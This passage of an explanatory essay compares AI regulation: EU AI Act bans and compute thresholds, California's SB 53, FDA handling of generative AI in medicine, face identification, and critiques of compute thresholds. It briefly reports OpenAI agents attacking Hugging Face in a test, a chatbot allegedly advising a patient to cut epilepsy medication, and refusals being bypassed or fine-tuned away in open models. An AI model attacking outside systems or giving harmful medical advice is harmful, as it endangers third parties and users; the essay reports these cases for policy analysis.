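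The EU has continued to regulate uses. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Act's highest fines are therefore for prohibited uses rather than for breaches of the model rules.

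### California's higher threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a foundation model almost as the European Parliament did in 2023, as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law covers only "frontier models", which are foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

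The table compares the three thresholds, using a model with 100 billion parameters as an example.

| Threshold | Legal effect | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Normally general-purpose in the EU, if it generates language, images or video | 170 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk in the EU | 17 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier model in California | 170 trillion |

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths. The law has no equivalent of the EU's duties for smaller general-purpose models, because it is meant to prevent disasters.

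### Medical advice from a product not sold for medicine

US medical-device law still depends on intended use. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers generally do not intend foundation models for such use. But a product that analyses a patient's case and recommends a treatment to that patient is a device, and one that the FDA focuses on.

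A chatbot can give the same recommendation without its developer selling it as a medical product. OpenAI told *Newsweek* that its terms make clear ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Lebanon24's *تشات جي بي تي في مواجهة القضاء... اتهامات بتقديم نصائح طبية خطيرة*. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's remit.

A disclaimer may not be enough to establish that a product isn't intended for medical use, because under FDA rules the product's design and the way a company distributes it can also be evidence of intended use. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Health, which might strengthen an argument that the company expects medical use, although providing health information is not the same as offering a diagnosis.

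The FDA paper describes how a product can go beyond its declared purpose. An app that reports known interactions between a herb and a drug is low-risk, and the FDA generally leaves such apps alone. If the app runs on a general-purpose model, it might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice, even though the maker's stated purpose is the same.

In a pending lawsuit, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle woman allege that she reduced her epilepsy medicine on ChatGPT's advice before she died of a seizure in February 2026. No court has ruled on the allegations. In November, Senator Patty Murray demanded an explanation from OpenAI and pointed out that the FDA does not review such products, as Infobae's *Una senadora de Estados Unidos exigió a OpenAI explicar por qué ChatGPT* (2026) reports. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said ChatGPT does not replace medical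 care.

The FDA set out its latest thinking in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper outlines a way to rate a product's risk by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the results of an error would be. It does not settle which functions make a product a device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, while the developer of the underlying model could choose to send the FDA confidential information about it.

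The paper also discusses testing devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with examinations and supervised practice, because nobody can try every possible input. It also raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a product less directive.

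None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes the paper as a basis for discussion, with comments due by 19 October. MedTech Dive reports that by September the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI. It had granted "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval, to a few generative AI devices, including tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists.

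A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). States also have medical licensing laws, which concern the practice of medicine, not a product's label. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania medical board's May 2026 action over a chatbot as the first of its kind.

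### Two ways to identify a face

The EU's AI Act treats searching a database to identify people in security-camera footage as a high-risk use. Companies that sell software for this will have to test its accuracy, manage its risks and keep records, and two people will normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties did not yet apply at the end of 2026. The Act already bans building such a database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, and it tightly limits police use of live identification in public places. The EU's data-protection law also applies.

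A passport gate might use the same face network only to check that a traveller matches the passport. The Act's high-risk category for remote identification excludes this kind of verification, so the Act's treatment of a task-specific model still depends on its purpose.

The rules for models would not cover the face network. Training it would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming 75 billion operations per photograph and 20 passes through 17 million photographs. That is roughly 1/4,000 of the EU's lower threshold. The network also produces lists of numbers rather than language or pictures.

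A general-purpose model that can recognise people in photographs is covered by the rules for models, but those rules don't specifically limit identifying people by their faces. If another company uses the model to build a tool that searches camera footage for people, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The law is less clear when a chatbot user uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for the person's name. The provider does not offer the chatbot for identification, and the Act defines remote identification as a comparison with a reference database. It is unclear whether the faces a model learned during training count as such a database. Data-protection law may still apply, but the immediate safeguard is that the model is trained to refuse.

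In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, OpenAI reported that in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy at naming them fell to zero. Anthropic likewise tells customers that Claude will not name people from their faces. These are the companies' own claims about ordinary use, and they don't show how often a determined user could get around a refusal. Someone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it to stop refusing.

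### Regulating uses, models or both

Supporters of use-based rules argue that the harm a model can do depends on the job it is used for. A model that misreads one letter in ten may be good enough to sort complaints but not to decide who gets a loan, and only someone who knows the job can set the standard. France, Germany and Italy also feared that duties on the models themselves would burden European developers before anyone knew how customers would use the models.

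A customer may be unable to find or fix a fault in a rented model. The FDA admits that device makers may struggle to learn how a foundation model works or what data it contains, although they remain responsible for the finished device. If ten banks rent the same model, investigating its training data separately would waste effort, and no bank could demand the data on its own. The EU's requirement that developers share information deals with this better than the FDA's voluntary files would.

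Rules for uses also work poorly when nobody has chosen a harmful use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a test, before any customer was involved. In the Seattle case, nobody had sold the chatbot as a way to manage epilepsy.

Rules for models also have limits, because a provider cannot test every possible use before release and a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's game scores showed.

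There is a strong case for combining rules for models with rules for uses. Developers are best placed to deal with training data, dangerous abilities and theft of the model, while companies that use the model can set accuracy standards and arrange human review. However, a company that both trains a model and sells a product built on it may have to follow two sets of rules, and regulators have to decide who was at fault when something goes wrong.

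### Objections to measuring compute

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek's R1 is an example. Its base model used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Yet R1's mathematics scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. A small model for designing molecules might be dangerous and still fall far below every threshold.

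Compute is an even weaker measure of generality. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT took only about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to pretrain, but it could attempt many kinds of written requests. A chess model could use a hundred times as much compute and still only play chess. The Commission's condition about language and pictures excludes the chess model, but the small InstructGPT would count as general-purpose only if the Commission made an exception.

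In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least with a given training method. Heim and Koessler did not think compute alone should decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act partly follows this approach, because providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate smaller models.

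Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the largest AI developers as companies, for instance those that spend more than a set amount on research. Regulation would then cover a company's risky tests and internal use as well as its released models. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction with its revenue test. But a spending threshold could miss a small company with an efficient method, just as a compute threshold can miss an efficiently trained model.
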